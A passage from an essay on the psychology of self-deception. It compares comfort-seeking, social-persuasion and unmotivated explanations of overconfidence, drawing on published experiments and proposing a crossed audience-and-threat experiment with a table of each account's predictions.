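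The debates are better evidence that arguing for a claim changes people's beliefs than that people deceive themselves to win. Debaters whose beliefs matched their side got slightly higher marks, but the difference could have been due to chance. Debaters in general thought of almost one more argument for their own side than for the other, which explained about 14% of the shift in factual beliefs and 44% of the shift in confidence. People who have thought of more reasons for a claim may find it more plausible whether or not they want to convince anyone.

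To separate these explanations, Zhang and Rand (2024), in *Self-Persuasion When Incentivized to Persuade Other People*, paid some people to write messages persuading others to support or oppose a social issue, and paid others only to summarise the arguments on one side. If summarising changes people's beliefs as much as persuading does, the change doesn't require a wish to persuade. Rand lists the published paper (2025) under the title *Self-persuasion does not imply self-deception*, so he and Zhang evidently think researchers have been too quick to infer the motive. The objection is weaker against the Munich experiments, in which people gave their estimates before arguing for anything, though some may already have been rehearsing arguments in their heads.

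### Bias with nobody listening

The audience made less difference than one might expect in all these experiments. In Munich, people who knew nothing about the interviews put their chance of being in the top two at 57.8% in one experiment and 54.4% in the other, though accurate estimates would have averaged 50%. In Soldà and colleagues' online study, people who expected no audience overrated their rank by about 19 points, even though accurate estimates paid more. Writing the essay first added only about 4 points.

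The simplest version of the social account doesn't predict this much private bias, but not all of the bias can be counted as evidence for the comfort hypothesis either. The quiz was fairly easy, with people answering about 24 of the 30 questions correctly. Moore and Healy predict that people will overrate their rank on an easy test and slightly underestimate their score, and Soldà and colleagues' participants did both.

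If the unmotivated account is right, private overconfidence should turn into modesty when the task is hard. *Explaining Apparently Inaccurate Self-assessments of Relative Performance* (Protte, 2025) revisits a 2005 experiment by Hoelzl and Rustichini in which people voted on whether to award a bonus by test results or by lottery. Anyone who expected to do better than most had a reason to vote for test results. When the task was difficult and real money was at stake, most people in the original experiment seemed to expect to do worse than others. They presumably would not have expected this if they were biased to protect their pride in private.

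People's use of excuses is better evidence that they protect their view of themselves. *Self-Serving Bias and Self-Deception*, by von Hippel, Shakarchi and Lakin, reports three experiments on people who rated a task as more important if they had succeeded at it than if they had failed. These people cheated on maths problems, but only when they could excuse the cheating as unintentional. *The slow decay and quick revival of self-deception* describes a related pattern, in which people who could gain by lying often lie only a little, which leaves them some room to feel honest.

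Someone who cared only about money would cheat as much as she could get away with. These participants seem to have cared what they thought of themselves. But an excuse is also useful if someone else finds out, and participants may reasonably wonder whether anyone is checking. The shock experiments don't have this problem and remain the best evidence that bias can occur in private without a social purpose.

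### Preparing for an audience

Defenders of the social account can reply that people prepare for audiences they may meet later, because nobody can suddenly produce the confidence von Hippel and Trivers describe when an interviewer arrives.

Some evidence supports this. Scientific American describes a study in which von Hippel and others followed nearly 900 Australian schoolboys for two years. Boys who overrated their athletic ability became more popular, but overconfidence didn't predict better results in sport or school, or the better mental health that Taylor and Brown would have expected. Overrating one's intelligence didn't make anyone more popular, perhaps because teenage boys care more about sport. The study was observational, so some other trait could have made the boys both overconfident and popular.

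Almost any belief might impress someone some day, so the reply as it stands is as hard to refute as the claim that every gloomy belief is secretly comforting. If a woman overrates herself in front of other people, a social theorist can say she is persuading them, and if she does it alone, that she is practising. The theorist could even say that people who misread the striped patterns in the shock experiments were practising looking calm.

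The social account is easier to repair, though, because researchers can control an audience more easily than a hidden feeling. If people prepare for likely audiences, their bias should depend on what those audiences reward. A pool hustler makes money by seeming worse than he is, so he should come to underrate his own game. Researchers could pay people to convince strangers that they had done badly on a test, then ask them in private how they had done. The social account predicts that people's estimates of their own performance will fall. The comfort hypothesis gives no reason for this, since a low opinion of oneself is unpleasant and people would be paid whether or not they believed what they told the strangers.

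### Crossing the audience with a threat

Even the Munich experiments don't rule out the comfort hypothesis, because an interview is frightening as well as social. Someone who expects to face four strangers may calm her nerves by telling herself that she did well. To separate the two motives, researchers would need to vary the audience and the threat independently and ask about the same belief each time.

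Researchers could start with the Munich design. Everyone takes a test in a group of four, and the researchers know who came in the top two. After the test, they randomly assign people to four conditions. In two of these, people learn that anyone outside the top two will receive a painful but safe electric shock, and in the other two there is no shock. In one condition of each pair, people also learn that they will earn money by convincing strangers, in a short anonymous note, that they were in the top two. In the other, they learn that nobody will ever connect their answers with them. Before writing anything, everyone privately estimates their chance of being in the top two, with the same reward for accuracy.

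A person's beliefs can't change her rank, so she can't avoid the shock by being confident or writing a good note. The researchers would measure sweating, which rises with anxiety, to check that the shock frightened people and that the note didn't. The table shows how far the average estimate should depart from 50% under each account. Much of the table is inference, because the accounts' defenders haven't discussed this experiment.

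| Account | Alone, no shock | Alone, shock | Audience, no shock | Audience, shock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort hypothesis, strong version | A little too high, to protect pride | Much too high | Same as alone without a shock | Same as alone with a shock |
| Social account | Accurate | Accurate | Too high | Too high by the same amount |
| Social account, if people prepare for audiences | Somewhat too high | Same as without a shock | Higher still | Same as without a shock |
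| Unmotivated account | Depends on how hard the test was | The same | The same | The same |
| Error-management account | Close to accurate | Too low, if minds lean towards alarm | Too high, if modesty costs more | The two tendencies pull against each other |
| By-product account | A little too high | Higher, unless dread holds the person's attention | Same as alone without a shock | Same as alone with a shock |

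Suppose the averages, in the same order, were 55%, 61%, 60% and 66%. The threat would have added 6 points and the audience 5, with or without the other, and the strong versions of both accounts would be wrong. If the averages were 55%, 55%, 61% and 61%, the threat would have had no effect, and the comfort hypothesis would have failed under conditions that favor it. The 5 points above 50% in the first cell wouldn't support any account until the researchers had repeated the experiment with a harder test, because an easy test could produce them without a motive.

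The experiment is feasible. If estimates varied as much as they did in Munich, about 450 people would give an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point effect of either the shock or the audience. Finding out whether an audience changes the effect of the shock by 5 points would take about four times as many.

An experiment with brief shocks wouldn't separate the comfort hypothesis from the by-product account, because almost everyone can cope with knowing that one is coming. Researchers would need a truth that some people might be unable to bear, and they can't ethically create one. They could instead recruit patients waiting for the result of a serious medical test, ask a random half of them to write to a relative about their chances, and compare everyone's private estimates with the results. They would also need to ask the patients how they felt over the following months, to see whether those who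 had been too hopeful took longer to recover from bad news.
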